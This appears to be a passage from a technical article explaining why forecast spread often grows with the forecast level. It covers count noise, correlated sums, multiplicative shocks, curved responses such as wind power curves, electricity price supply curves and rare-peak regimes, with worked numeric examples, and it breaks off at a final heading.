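# Heteroscedastic forecast uncertainty: why prediction spread grows with the level of the target and how to detect it

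## What does it mean for forecast spread to grow with the level?

Errors are heteroscedastic when their variance changes from case to case, and homoscedastic when every case has the same variance. Forecast errors often grow with the level of the forecast, which is the predicted mean or median and is known before the outcome. A retailer who expects to sell 40 coats on a Tuesday will usually miss by a few, but the same retailer, expecting to sell 600 on the first cold Saturday of the year, can easily miss by a hundred. Electricity prices and river flows behave similarly. The spread of a forecast is the width of the range of outcomes the forecaster allows for. A forecaster who ignores the link between level and spread will typically use one margin of error for every case, which will be too wide on quiet days and too narrow on busy ones.

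### The forecast as a distribution

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a probabilistic forecast as a probability distribution over the possible outcomes of a future event. The mean μ of this predictive distribution is the average outcome, and its variance σ² = E[(Y − μ)²] is the average squared distance between the outcome Y and μ. The standard deviation σ is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the target. The τ-quantile is the value that the outcome is at or below with probability τ, so the 0.5-quantile is the median.

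Many forecasters publish a single number, a point forecast, and the residual is the observed value minus that number. The best number to publish depends on how misses are penalised. The mean minimises expected squared error, the median minimises expected absolute error, and the τ-quantile minimises expected pinball loss (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026, *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*). For a forecast quantile q, the pinball loss is τ(y − q) if the outcome y lands above q and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it lands below. At τ = 0.9, a forecast one unit too low is penalised nine times as heavily as one that is one unit too high, so the best q is high enough that only one outcome in ten exceeds it.

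A pair of quantiles makes a prediction interval. The central 90% interval runs from the 0.05-quantile to the 0.95-quantile, which for a normal distribution is μ ± 1.645σ. An interval's coverage is the share of outcomes that land inside it. Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 90% intervals contain about 90% of outcomes. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, warned that intervals tend to be too narrow in practice because models predict new data less accurately than the data they were fitted to. More important here, Landsgesell and colleagues caution that calibration is typically an aggregate property, and good calibration over a whole data set does not establish that the individual forecasts are right. Calibration by level is stricter because it requires stated probabilities to match observed frequencies separately among low,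 middle and high forecasts.

Forecasters compare whole distributions using scores such as the negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The NLL is −log p(y), where p is the predictive density and y is the actual outcome. For a normal distribution it equals, up to a constant, ln σ + (y − μ)²/(2σ²). Raising σ increases the first term and shrinks the second. The expected score is lowest when σ² equals the true average of the squared residuals, so a model can learn its spread from this loss. The CRPS is ∫(F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx, where F(x) is the forecast probability of an outcome no greater than x, and 1{x ≥ y} is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Both scores are strictly proper, meaning that no other forecast has as low an expected score as the true distribution. The NLL penalizes false confidence much more heavily. For an outcome 30 units above the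 mean of a normal forecast, the NLL (without its constant) is 19.6 if the stated σ is 5 and 4.1 if it is 20, while the CRPS is 27.2 and 19.9.

The CRPS has the units of the target. It equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantiles, so a small change in the CRPS can hide a large change at an individual quantile. In *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (2026), a study of electricity load, a correction to a normal predictive distribution lowered the CRPS by only 1.2%, from 285 to 281 MW, but lowered the loss at the 1% quantile by 14%.

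### Spread as a function of the level

Davidian and Carroll (1986), in *Variance Function Estimation*, treat estimating the error variance as a regression problem, using a formula that computes the variance from known quantities and parameters estimated from the data. They object to treating this variance function only as a step toward a better estimate of the mean. An engineer who wants to state the likely error of a new prediction needs the variance function itself.

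When the known quantity is the level, the usual form is

standard deviation = c × level^γ

where c is a constant and γ is the scaling exponent. With γ = 0 the spread is constant. With γ = 1/2 it grows like the square root of the level, as in the Poisson distribution for counts, whose variance equals its mean. With γ = 1 it is proportional to the level, and errors are a fixed percentage of the forecast. Between 0 and 1 something happens that confuses many discussions of the subject: the absolute spread grows while the percentage spread shrinks. A Poisson count with mean 100 has a standard deviation of 10, or 10%; with mean 10,000 it has a standard deviation of 100, or 1%. Whether high forecasts are "less certain" then depends on the unit of account. Some works state the power law for the variance, as *Weighted least squares methods for prediction in the functional data linear model* (2009)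 does under the name "power of the mean", and the exponent there is 2γ.

Such a formula can fit laboratory data well, though less well at low levels. Rocke (2025), in *Data Transformations and Variance*, analysed 91 instrument readings from samples with 11 known concentrations of zinc. Across the ten non-zero concentrations, the mean reading rose from about 317 to about 181,000, and the standard deviation averaged 3.8% of the mean. Individual groups, each with 7 to 11 readings, ranged from 1.4% to 9.3%. At zero concentration the standard deviation was still 205, so Rocke wrote the variance as 205² + (0.0379 × level)². In this formula the spread is nearly constant well below a reading of about 5,400 and nearly proportional to the level well above it. The 205 is much less certain than the 0.0379, because it comes from eight blank samples and the readings at the two lowest non-zero concentrations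 had standard deviations of only 13 and 28. Exponents above 1 also occur. In Rocke's other data set, the survival times of 48 poisoned animals in 12 groups, the fitted γ was 1.98.

A power law of this kind describes the pattern without explaining it; several quite different mechanisms lead to similar exponents.

### Growth with the horizon, and bursts in time

Spread also changes for reasons unrelated to the level. The most familiar is the horizon, the time between the forecast and the outcome. Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, studied 1,307 forecasts of annual German GDP growth from 1991 to 2022 and modelled the size of the error as a function of the horizon alone. For a forecaster who in mid-September predicts growth of 2.1% for the current year and 1.7% for the next, their results suggest 80% intervals of about ±0.35 and ±2 percentage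 points, so the lower forecast has an interval more than five times as wide. In the time series model that they matched to these data, the typical error is almost constant up to 10 weeks ahead, rises steeply between about 20 and 70 weeks, and is almost constant again from 80.

In a simple model, too, forecast spread can depend on the horizon but not on the level. Hitchcock's forecasting course, *STAT 520*, covers the first-order moving-average model, in which each value equals a fixed mean plus the latest random shock and a multiple θ of the previous shock. Whatever the mean, the error variance is σ² one step ahead and σ²(1 + θ²) at every longer horizon, where σ² is the variance of the shocks. With θ = 0.5, the standard deviation rises by 12% from the first step to the second and then stays constant.

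An analyst can mistake the effect of horizon for an effect of level. In a growing series, forecasts at longer horizons are both higher and less certain, so a plot that pools all horizons will show spread increasing with the level even if it does not at any single horizon.

Volatility that clusters in time is the other pattern commonly confused with spread that grows with the level. *Beyond Static Uncertainty* (Wang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of wind power, which is steady in calm weather and fluctuates violently in storms, and financial markets, where long quiet periods alternate with bursts of turbulence. Econometricians model this with recursions such as σₜ² = ω + a·eₜ₋₁² + b·σₜ₋₁², the best-known GARCH model, in which today's variance depends on yesterday's squared error e² and yesterday's variance. The forecast level does not appear in this equation either, so a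 calm month and a month of panic can have the same expected return but different variances.

Storms can bring high output and high volatility together, which makes it hard to tell from the data as a whole whether spread follows the level or recent turbulence. In a calm period, a high forecast should have a wide interval if spread follows the level and a narrow one if it follows recent turbulence. The analyst therefore has to compare low and high forecasts at the same horizon and in similar periods before attributing any difference in spread to the level.

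### Noise and ignorance

Even when spread does grow with the level, it can do so for two reasons with very different remedies. The outcome may be noisier at high levels, or the forecaster may know less about them. The law of total variance separates the two. Let Z stand for what the forecaster does not know about the right model, for instance which of several fitted models is correct. Given Z, the outcome Y has mean μ(Z) and variance σ²(Z), so the average of Y² is E[σ²(Z)] + E[μ(Z)²]. Subtracting the square of the overall mean, (E[μ(Z)])², leaves

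Var(Y) = E[σ²(Z)] + Var(μ(Z)).

The average of the models' variances is irreducible noise, also called aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if the forecaster knew the true distribution. The variance of the models' means is estimation uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data.

Suppose four equally plausible models forecast an ordinary hour of electricity demand at 98, 100, 100 and 102 units, each with a standard deviation of 5. The noise term is 25 and the estimation term is 2, so the total standard deviation is √27, or about 5.2. For a peak hour, the models predict 380, 390, 410 and 420, each with a standard deviation of 20. The noise term is 400 and the estimation term is 250, so the total standard deviation is about 25.5. Disagreement between the models accounts for 7% of the variance in the ordinary hour and 38% in the peak hour. This pattern is typical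 because high values are usually rare and, as *Multivariate Bayesian Last Layer for Regression with Uncertainty Quantification and Decomposition* (2024) notes, estimation uncertainty tends to be larger where training data are sparse. More data on peak hours would reduce the estimation term but not the noise term.

*Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) used a single constant noise variance in its experiments, so all variation in spread across inputs came from the estimation term. When a forecaster of this kind produces wider intervals at high levels, the extra width gives no information about whether the target is noisier there.

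It is a mistake to treat every residual as noise. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) studies neural networks that imitate deterministic engineering simulations, in which the same input always produces the same output. The fitted residual variance is still above zero because the network does not reproduce every feature of the simulated result, so the paper treats this variance as model error. Similarly, if a demand forecast leaves out the weather, some of the apparent noise at the peaks would disappear with a better model.

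The formula is also limited because it tracks only variances, as *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out. If two models predict the same mean for a peak hour but one gives it a standard deviation of 5 and the other 35, the estimation term is zero even though the models disagree about the spread.

### One band for every hour

Suppose a forecaster's point forecasts are right on average and the errors follow a normal distribution. In 90% of hours the forecast is ordinary and the errors have a standard deviation of 5. In the other 10% the forecast is a peak and the standard deviation is 20. An hour counts as a peak if its forecast is high, regardless of actual demand. The implied exponent γ depends on the ratio of peak to ordinary forecasts. It is 1 if peak forecasts are four times as large as ordinary ones, and 1/2 if they are sixteen times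 as large.

A forecaster who wants 90% intervals with one width for all hours needs a half-width h that satisfies 0.9 × P(|error| < h in ordinary hours) + 0.1 × P(|error| < h in peaks) = 0.9, which gives h of about 10.1. Computing one standard deviation from all the errors instead gives √(0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 400) = 7.9, and the normal formula then gives a half-width of 13.0.

| Interval | Coverage, ordinary hours | Coverage, peak hours | Coverage, all hours |
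|---|---|---|---|
| ±10.1 everywhere | 96% | 39% | 90% |
| ±13.0 everywhere | 99% | 48% | 94% |
| ±8.2 in ordinary hours, ±32.9 in peaks | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The ±10.1 band passes a check of overall coverage because it misses about 100 times in 1,000 hours, as intended, but 61 of those misses fall in the 100 peak hours. The ±13.0 band misses less often overall than intended, yet it still misses in more than half of the peak hours.

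If the same numbers are daily sales, a planner who stocks up to the top of a 90% interval plans to run short on 5% of days. With the constant band, the shop runs short on about 2% of ordinary days and 31% of peak days, and the average unmet demand on a peak day is 3.9 units. Stocking 8.2 units above the forecast on ordinary days and 32.9 above it on peak days cuts that unmet demand to 0.4 units. The average safety stock rises only from 10.1 units to 10.7, because the planner mostly moves stock from ordinary days to peak days.

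A grid operator who sizes reserve capacity from the constant band faces the same 31% in peak hours and has fewer ways to make up a shortfall. Unsold coats can be kept for the next day, but electricity mostly has to come from plants that can run at that moment. In peak hours, the fewest plants are idle and replacement power costs the most.

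## Why do real quantities fluctuate more when they are large?

### Counting

Some spread remains even when the forecaster has the expected value right. Suppose 100,000 people live within reach of a shop, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of visiting on a given day. The expected number of visitors is 100, and the variance is 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.999, or 99.9. When the individual chances are small, the variance of such a count almost equals its mean μ. In the limit, the count follows a Poisson distribution, which has a standard deviation of √μ, so γ is 1/2.

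Real counts usually vary more than this because the chances themselves change from day to day. Rain keeps many people at home at once. Suppose that each day's expected count is μ multiplied by a random factor with mean 1 and variance α. By the law of total variance, the counting noise μ and the variance of the shifting mean, αμ², add up:

variance = μ + αμ².

The negative binomial distribution, the usual model for such counts, has this variance, and α is its overdispersion parameter. An α of 0.04 means that the daily factor has a standard deviation of √0.04, or 20%.

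| Mean count | Standard deviation, Poisson | Standard deviation, α = 0.04 | As a share of the mean, α = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2.2 | 54% |
| 25 | 5 | 7.1 | 28% |
| 100 | 10 | 22 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2,002 | 20% |

The two terms are equal at μ = 1/α, which is 25 here. Counting noise dominates well below this crossover, where γ is close to 1/2, and the daily factor dominates well above it, where γ is close to 1. The local exponent is 3/4 at the crossover and already 0.9 at a mean of 100. More customers average out the counting noise, but they cannot bring the percentage error below √α. The Poisson formula understates the spread by only 7% for a product with mean sales of 4, but by a factor of 20 for one that sells 10,000, so a check on slow-selling goods can make the formula look adequate for all products.

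Allegri, Nauta and De Domenico (2026), in *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling*, derive the same formula for counts of words, species, genes and other items in repeated samples. They repeatedly split the samples into two groups and estimated each item's α in both. The estimates agreed in all but one data set, so α appears to be a stable property of an item rather than an accident of the sample.

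Disease counts also show spread growing with the level. Johnson, Gramacy and colleagues (2017), in *Phenomenological forecasting of disease incidence using heteroskedastic Gaussian processes*, forecast weekly dengue cases in San Juan, Puerto Rico, where the scatter was much larger in the 1991/1992 season than in 2000/2001. They first modelled the logarithm of the count plus one, which would even out the spread if errors were proportional to the level. The logarithm over-corrected, stretching the scatter at low counts and compressing it at high ones. A square root, which suits γ = 1/2, worked much better. Overdispersed counts would behave this way if many weeks fell near or below the crossover, where percentage errors are largest.

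### Sums of many parts

A city's electricity demand is the sum of what its households use. Let there be N households, each with the same mean and a standard deviation s, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of the total is

N s² + N(N − 1) ρ s².

The mean grows in proportion to N. If the households are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is s√N, so γ is 1/2. If they are perfectly correlated, ρ is 1 and the standard deviation is sN, so γ is 1.

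Even very weak correlation changes the result. Suppose each household uses 1 kW on average with a standard deviation of 1 kW. For 100 households, the standard deviation of the total is 10 kW if they are independent and 14 kW if ρ = 0.01. For 10,000 households, the figures are 100 kW and 1,005 kW, or 1% and 10% of the mean. The correlated part of the variance exceeds the independent part above about N = 1/ρ, which is 100 households here. The formula has the same shape as the one for overdispersed counts because in both cases a shared influence, such as a cold front, correlates the parts.

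Researchers in many fields have measured how fluctuations grow with the mean. Ecologists call the resulting power law Taylor's law, after L. R. Taylor, who described it for animal populations in 1961. Physicists call it fluctuation scaling. Eisler, Bartos and Kertész (2007), in *Fluctuation scaling in complex systems*, collected results from across the sciences, added some of their own, and found that the exponent γ is mostly between 1/2 and 1.

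| Quantity | γ |
|---|---|
| Crop yields, by area of land (1938) | 0.62 |
| Emails sent by each employee of one company | 0.52 to 0.72 |
| Documents printed by each user of one printer | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Weekly data traffic through Internet routers | 0.75 |
| Weekly precipitation at 22,928 weather stations | 0.77 |
| Value traded in each New York stock | 0.68 to 0.87 |
| Yearly seed production of trees, three data sets | 0.90 to 0.97 |
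| Cell counts in more than 2,000 species | about 1 |

The ranges for emails, printing and stocks come from changing the length of the time window. Longer windows generally give higher exponents, partly for an arithmetic reason. In a one-second window a person sends either no email or one, so the variance is the mean minus the square of the mean. When the mean is tiny, the variance almost equals the mean, and γ is 1/2 whatever the person's habits. An exponent estimated from hourly sales may therefore not hold for weekly totals.

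Most of these studies also compare different units, such as busy routers with quiet ones, while a forecaster compares high and low forecasts for the same unit. The exponent can differ between the two comparisons. Eisler and colleagues grouped stocks by typical trading activity and measured the spread within each group on a single day. They obtained an exponent of 0.89, well above the one they found by following each stock over time.

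### Can the exponent identify the cause?

An exponent γ of 1/2 suggests independent parts and an exponent of 1 suggests a common influence, but a value in between need not be a mixture of the two. Eisler and colleagues give a counterexample in which group i contains i fair coins, each with 0 on one side and i on the other. The mean of the total is proportional to i², and the standard deviation is proportional to √i × i, so γ is exactly 3/4 although all the coins are independent. This happens because the larger groups have larger parts as well as more of them. Similarly, the most heavily traded companies on the stock exchange also have larger transactions. From the measured link between the number and size of trades, Eisler and colleagues calculated that γ should be 0.70 over very short windows, and the observed value was 0.69. They conclude that the exponent alone is not enough to identify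 the underlying process, although it can be used to rule some processes out.

Values of γ between 1/2 and 1 may not require any specific process. In *A process-independent explanation for the general form of Taylor's Law*, Xiao, Locey and White (2014) took 115 ecological data sets and kept only the total number of individuals and the number of sites or surveys behind each data point. They then divided each total among the sites or surveys at random, choosing from all possible divisions. The simulated means and variances followed power laws closely, and γ fell between 1/2 and 1 in 85% of cases. The random divisions were much worse at predicting the exponent of a particular data set. The real exponent lay outside the central 95% of the simulated ones in 40% of the comparisons across sites and 29% of those across time. The general form of the law is therefore weak evidence for any mechanism,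 but the exact exponent may still carry some information.

Pooling items creates another difficulty because, as Allegri and colleagues show, items with different values of α have their crossovers at different means. Plotted together, their curves look like a single power law with an intermediate exponent. A retailer who fits γ = 0.8 to an entire catalogue may therefore have a formula that describes none of its products.

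Chance alone can produce the pattern if the distribution is skewed. When many small groups are drawn from one skewed distribution, a group that happens to contain a very large value has both a high average and a high variance, so the two rise together across groups. *Spatial and temporal autocorrelations affect Taylor's law for US county populations* credits the general result to Cohen and Xu. For large groups, the apparent γ is about half the skewness divided by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a share of the mean. The exponential distribution has a skewness of 2 and a coefficient of variation of 1, so its random groups give γ = 1. A forecaster can avoid this error by sorting cases by the forecast, which is made before the outcome, instead of by the average outcome.

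### Multiplicative shocks and growth

Many quantities are products. A shop's revenue is the number of passers-by, times the share who enter, times the share who buy, times the average purchase. If each factor can be off by about 10%, independently of the others, the errors of the logarithms add and the revenue is off by about √4 × 10%, or 20%. The percentage is the same for small and large shops, so the spread is proportional to revenue and γ is 1.

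The lognormal distribution describes a product of many such factors. Its logarithm is normal with some standard deviation s, and its own standard deviation is

mean × √(exp(s²) − 1).

With s = 0.2, the standard deviation is 20.2% of the mean at every level. The 90% interval runs from 0.72 to 1.39 times the median, which is 72 to 139 for a median of 100 and about 7,200 to 13,900 for a median of 10,000. The interval extends further above the median than below it, so a symmetric band of the same width would have both limits too low.

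The same 20% shock appeared above as the overdispersion of 0.04. A large count behaves like a multiplicative quantity with a little counting noise added. Laboratory instruments follow the same pattern except at low levels, where their noise is roughly constant, as in Rocke's zinc readings.

Errors in growth compound over time. If a quantity's weekly growth has an independent error of 5%, its logarithm has a standard deviation of 5% × √16, or 20%, after 16 weeks. The percentage error grows with the horizon, but at any given horizon it is the same for large and small quantities.

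Finding γ = 1 in a growth record is little evidence of how the growth works. Giometto, Formentin and colleagues (2014), in *Sample and population exponents of generalized Taylor's law*, studied populations that are multiplied at each step by one of two factors, such as 2 or 1/4, depending on whether conditions are good or bad. In theory, the exponent can take many values, depending on how often conditions switch. In simulations of 10,000 populations over 400 steps, however, the fitted γ was close to 1 regardless of how often they switched. This happens because the luckiest population is so much larger than the rest that it dominates both the mean and the variance. If its size is M and there are R populations, the mean is about M/R and the variance about M²/R, so the variance rises as the square of the mean. The number of populations needed to see the true exponent grows exponentially with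 the length of the record. *Macroecological laws describe variation and diversity in microbial communities* reports the same proportional spread for rare and abundant microbes, but notes that biased sampling can also produce it.

### Curved responses

The target may also be a function of something else that the forecaster has to predict. Let y = g(x), and let x have a mean x₀ and a standard deviation s. Close to x₀ the function is nearly a straight line with slope g′(x₀), so an error in x becomes an error in y about g′(x₀) times as large. This approximation is the delta method:

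variance of y ≈ g′(x₀)² × s².

If the uncertainty in x is constant, the spread of y grows with the level wherever the curve gets steeper as it rises. For y = xᵖ the slope is proportional to y^((p−1)/p), so γ is 1/2 for a square and 2/3 for a cube. It is 1 for an exponential and 2 for a reciprocal, y = 1/x. The reciprocal may explain the exponent of 1.98 that Rocke fitted to the survival times of poisoned animals, since γ would be 2 if the poison's speed of action, the reciprocal of survival time, varied by the same amount in every group.

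Wind power is the standard example. The power available to a turbine grows with the cube of the wind speed. A turbine might reach its maximum output, or rated power, of 3,000 kW at 12 m/s and shut down for safety at 25 m/s. If the wind speed forecast has a standard deviation of 1 m/s, the delta method gives a standard deviation in power of 188 kW at 6 m/s and 521 kW at 10 m/s. The spread grows by a factor of (10/6)², or about 2.8, because the slope of the cubic is proportional to the square of the speed. The table shows an exact calculation for a normally distributed wind speed.

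| Forecast wind speed | Mean output | Standard deviation | As a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 406 kW | 198 kW | 49% |
| 10 m/s | 1,781 kW | 512 kW | 29% |
| 12 m/s | 2,731 kW | 378 kW | 14% |
| 15 m/s | 3,000 kW | 11 kW | 0.4% |
| 24 m/s | 2,524 kW | 1,096 kW | 43% |

The approximation is within about 5% at 6 and 10 m/s. It fails at 12 m/s, where the curve has a corner and no single slope. The errors there are lopsided because the turbine can fall short of its rated power but cannot exceed it. *Uncertainty of short-term Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) attributes the skewed errors and asymmetric intervals of real wind forecasts to the curve's shape. At 15 m/s the spread almost vanishes because the output is the same over a wide range of speeds. In practice a little spread would remain because the conversion from wind to power is itself uncertain, as *Integrative Density Forecast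 and Uncertainty Quantification of Wind Power Generation* (2018) stresses.

At 24 m/s the turbine will probably run at full power but has a 16% chance of shutting down, and the spread in output is larger than at any other speed in the table. *Weather-Driven Flexibility Reserve Procurement* (2022), a study of offshore wind in New York, highlights this risk and models the chance of moving between regions of the power curve separately from the size of the speed error. The mean outputs at 12 and 24 m/s are similar, but the spread at 24 m/s is almost three times as large. A variance function that uses only the level would give both hours roughly the same interval, so the forecaster needs the wind speed too.

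The uncertainty in the input can also vary. *Uncertainty Sets For Wind Power Generation* (2015) models the variation in wind speed within an hour as a linear function of the average speed. If the variation were strictly proportional to the average speed, the spread of the output would grow with the cube of the speed and γ would rise from 2/3 to 1.

### Electricity prices

In a wholesale electricity market, the cheapest plants normally run first, and the price is roughly the running cost of the most expensive plant in use. The price therefore depends on the residual load, which is demand minus wind and solar output. *Have wind and solar energy increased electricity price volatility?* (Hirth, 2026) treats the day-ahead auction price as a forecast of the final price for the same delivery period. If the supply curve has a slope of b euros per MWh for each GW, an error of ε GW in the residual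 load forecast moves the price by b × ε. The variance of the price error is then b² times the variance of the load error, as in the delta method. With a load error of 2 GW, the price error is €2 per MWh at a slope of 1 and €16 per MWh at a slope of 8.

Whether spread grows with the price therefore depends on whether the curve steepens, as it does in Great Britain. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) compares day-ahead prices in 2023 and 2024 with the forecast residual load. When the residual load was at least 30 GW, the median price was £136.50 per MWh and 40% of prices were above £150. The spread of prices at a given residual load widened sharply at high loads. Part of that spread may come from changes in fuel prices over the two years, which the comparison does not control for.

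Trading data from Germany give more direct evidence of the mechanism. Hirsch and Ziel (2022), in *Simulation-based Forecasting for Intraday Power Markets*, modelled five-minute price changes in the hours before delivery, using trades from January 2016 to July 2020. They measured the steepness of the supply curve from the day-ahead auction, so it was known before the price changes they were forecasting. When the curve was steeper, price changes were more volatile and had heavier tails, meaning extreme changes were more frequent.

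The slope is only one of the two factors in the formula. In data from Nord Pool, the Nordic power exchange, *Using published bid/ask curves to error dress spot electricity price forecasts* (2018) finds that errors measured in volume instead of price become smaller as the forecast price rises, so the price spread at the top grows less than the slope alone would imply. In Hirth's model, batteries reduce the effective slope by releasing more power when prices rise. A fleet already discharging at full power for the evening peak cannot release more in response to a surprise, so this damping disappears in the hours when the curve is steepest.

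According to *Black swans or dragon kings?* (2011), supply curves account for price volatility but not for the severity of price spikes, which come from the bidding of participants who will pay almost any price to secure supply.

### Where the pattern stops or reverses

Spread cannot keep growing if the target has a ceiling. Suppose each of a hotel's 200 rooms fills independently with the same probability p. The variance of the number of occupied rooms is 200 × p × (1 − p), which is largest at half occupancy. The standard deviation is 7.1 rooms for a forecast of 100 rooms and 3.1 for a forecast of 190. Shared influences such as a cancelled conference would increase both, but occupancy still could not exceed a forecast of 190 by more than 10 rooms.

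A ceiling can also hide uncertainty. If a shop has 600 coats in stock and expects demand of 900 with a standard deviation of 150, recorded sales will be exactly 600 about 98% of the time. A forecaster who learns from those records would conclude that the busiest days are the most predictable, although demand is as uncertain as ever and the buyer needs to know that uncertainty for the next order.

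Electricity prices can become less predictable at the bottom of their range as well as at the top. Sánchez Canales, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical estimate of the electricity supply curve from market outcomes*, divided German data from 2019 to 2024 into 11 periods with stable supply conditions and fitted a curve to each. Most curves steepened at high residual load, and many of these, including those for the two periods that together cover 67% of the sample, were also steep at low residual load and flatter in the middle. By the delta method, the same load error moves the price most at the two ends, so spread is U-shaped in the level. The bottom of the curve can also change from hour to hour. *Electricity Price Forecasting using Sale and Purchase Curves* (2015) shows one hour when supply was extremely steep just below the market price and another when it was almost flat there. Where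 plants run regardless of the price, or wind and solar farms can switch off, the curve has a flat floor, and in Hirth's model load errors in those hours do not affect the price.

When γ is below 1, percentage errors shrink as the level rises. In the wind table, they fall from 49% at 6 m/s to 29% at 10 m/s, while the absolute error more than doubles.

German power prices during the energy crisis behaved the same way. In Hirth's model, more expensive fuel raises the whole supply curve and its slope by the same factor, which would leave the percentage error unchanged. In the data, the gap between the day-ahead price and later trading prices widened in euros when prices rose after 2021, but as a share of the average price it was smallest in 2021 and 2022, the years with the highest prices.

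## What do rare high values add to the spread?

The mechanisms described so far would make large values noisier even if they were common, but large values are usually rare as well. Machine learning researchers call this imbalance, a term from classification, where one class can have far more examples than another. The term covers several problems that affect the spread differently. A forecaster has few past peaks to learn from, often cannot tell whether a peak is coming, and may use a training method that pulls forecasts towards common values. Collecting more peaks does not solve all of these problems.

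### Few peaks to learn from

Suppose ordinary days and peak days follow different rules, so that the forecaster fits a separate regression to each regime. If a regression has k coefficients and n examples, and n is much larger than k, the error on a new day has a variance of roughly

σ² × (1 + k/n).

In the forecast error variance, σ² is irreducible noise and σ²k/n is the uncertainty from estimating k coefficients on n observations, which halves when n doubles. Suppose a dataset has 900 ordinary days with a noise standard deviation of 5 and 100 peak days with a noise standard deviation of 20. With ten coefficients per regime, the forecast error has a standard deviation of 5.03 on ordinary days and 21.0 on peak days. Ten thousand peak days would reduce the 21.0 to 20.01, but no amount of data could reduce it below 20.

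Because peaks are rare, the forecaster is also less sure how noisy they are. A standard deviation estimated from n normal residuals has a relative error of about 1/√(2n), which is 2% for 900 ordinary days, 7% for 100 peaks and 16% for 20 peaks.

Often no record shows which regime a past day belonged to. *Prediction Sets for High-Dimensional Mixture of Experts Models* (Javanmard, Shao and Bien, 2022) uses a model for this case, in which each regime has its own coefficients and noise variance, and the probability of each regime depends on the features. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating how likely each past observation is to have come from each regime and refitting each regime's regression with those probabilities as weights. A hundred days that each have a 30% chance of having been a peak therefore count for no more than 30 certain peaks.

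### Not knowing whether a peak is coming

Now suppose the forecaster has unlimited data and knows both regimes exactly. Sales on an ordinary day have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and on a peak day a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 20. The forecaster still does not know which kind of day tomorrow will be, only that it will be a peak with probability p. The mean is 50 + 150p, and by the law of total variance

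variance = (1 − p) × 25 + p × 400 + p(1 − p) × 150².

The last term comes from the gap between the two regimes.

| Probability of a peak | Mean | Standard deviation | Central 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5 | 42 to 58 |
| 0.01 | 51.5 | 16 | 42 to 59 |
| 0.1 | 65 | 46 | 42 to 200 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 76 | 44 to 226 |
| 0.9 | 185 | 49 | 50 to 232 |
| 1 | 200 | 20 | 167 to 233 |

The spread rises with the mean until the probability of a peak, p, reaches about 0.5, and then falls. At p = 0.1, the gap between the regime means accounts for 97% of the variance. If the forecaster knew each morning which regime would occur, the typical standard deviation would be √(0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 400), or 7.9, instead of 46.

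Many forecasters rarely give a rare event a probability above one half, so they would see only the rising half of this curve. That half can be very steep. Between p = 0.01 and p = 0.1, the mean rises by 26% while the standard deviation almost triples, a scaling exponent of about 4.5. Counting noise and proportional shocks give exponents between 1/2 and 1, so a much larger exponent just above the ordinary level is a reason to look for a second regime.

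A 1% chance of a peak triples the standard deviation but barely widens the 90% interval, because the interval excludes the top 5% of outcomes. Plotting spread against the median instead of the mean would leave almost no points in the middle of the plot, because the median is about 51 at p = 0.1 and about 197 at p = 0.9.

At p = 0.5 the outcome has only a 0.3% chance of landing within 25 units of the mean, so a single interval around 125 mostly covers very unlikely values. Javanmard and colleagues build a prediction set that splits into two intervals when the regimes are far apart and widens a regime's interval as that regime becomes more likely. In the sales example at p = 0.5, the ranges 42 to 58 and 167 to 233 together contain 90% of outcomes and have a total length of 82, compared with 182 for the central interval. In a simulation with two regimes, the method's 95% sets covered about 95%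 of new outcomes with only 100 observations in each training set.

Better information about tomorrow would reduce the standard deviation of 46, but data on more past peaks would not. For example, if a weather forecast splits the days with p = 0.1 into one fifth with a peak probability of 0.45 and four fifths with a probability of 0.0125, the typical standard deviation falls from 46 to 37.

### Forecasts pulled towards common values

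A model trained on squared error learns to predict the mean, which is 65 when p = 0.1. This forecast is about 15 too high on nine days in ten and about 135 too low on the tenth, so the errors cancel on average. An analyst who looks only at the peak days will find a large underprediction, even though no other single forecast has a lower expected squared error.

Kowatsch, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Imbalance in Regression Datasets*, present this kind of pattern as a failure of learning. They generated targets that cluster around 0 and 1 and trained a small neural network on absolute error. They kept the number of cases near 1 fixed and added cases near 0 until these were 20 times as common. The mean absolute error for cases near 1 rose from 0.09 to 0.90, while the overall error fell from 0.10 to 0.05. But the median minimizes expected absolute error, and when the features leave doubt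 about which cluster a case belongs to, the median moves to the common cluster as the odds shift. At least part of the increase in error near 1 is therefore the correct response to the new odds. Sorting the errors by observed value cannot separate that part from poor learning.

Rarity can also cause a genuine bias. Suppose one feature identifies peak days perfectly, and the forecaster fits its coefficient with a ridge penalty, which adds λ × (coefficient)² to the sum of squared errors to keep the coefficient small. The true coefficient is 150, the gap between the regimes. The penalty multiplies it by S/(S + λ), where S = n × p(1 − p) measures how much the feature varies in the data. With 1,000 days and λ = 10, the average forecast for a peak day is 187 if the data contain 100 peaks, but only 125 if they contain 10. Grouping days by their forecast reveals this bias, because days with a forecast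 of 125 average 200.

A model with this bias is likely to report too little spread at peaks. If the forecaster sets the standard deviation at 10% of the forecast level, the peak day gets 12.5 instead of 20, and its 90% interval runs from 105 to 146, below almost every peak. Measuring the disagreement among several such models does not help much, because the same penalty pulls all of them to roughly the same wrong value. The problem also arises without a penalty. Several well-trained squared-error models would all forecast about 65 at p = 0.1, so their disagreement would not measure the true standard deviation of 46.

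### Record-breaking weather

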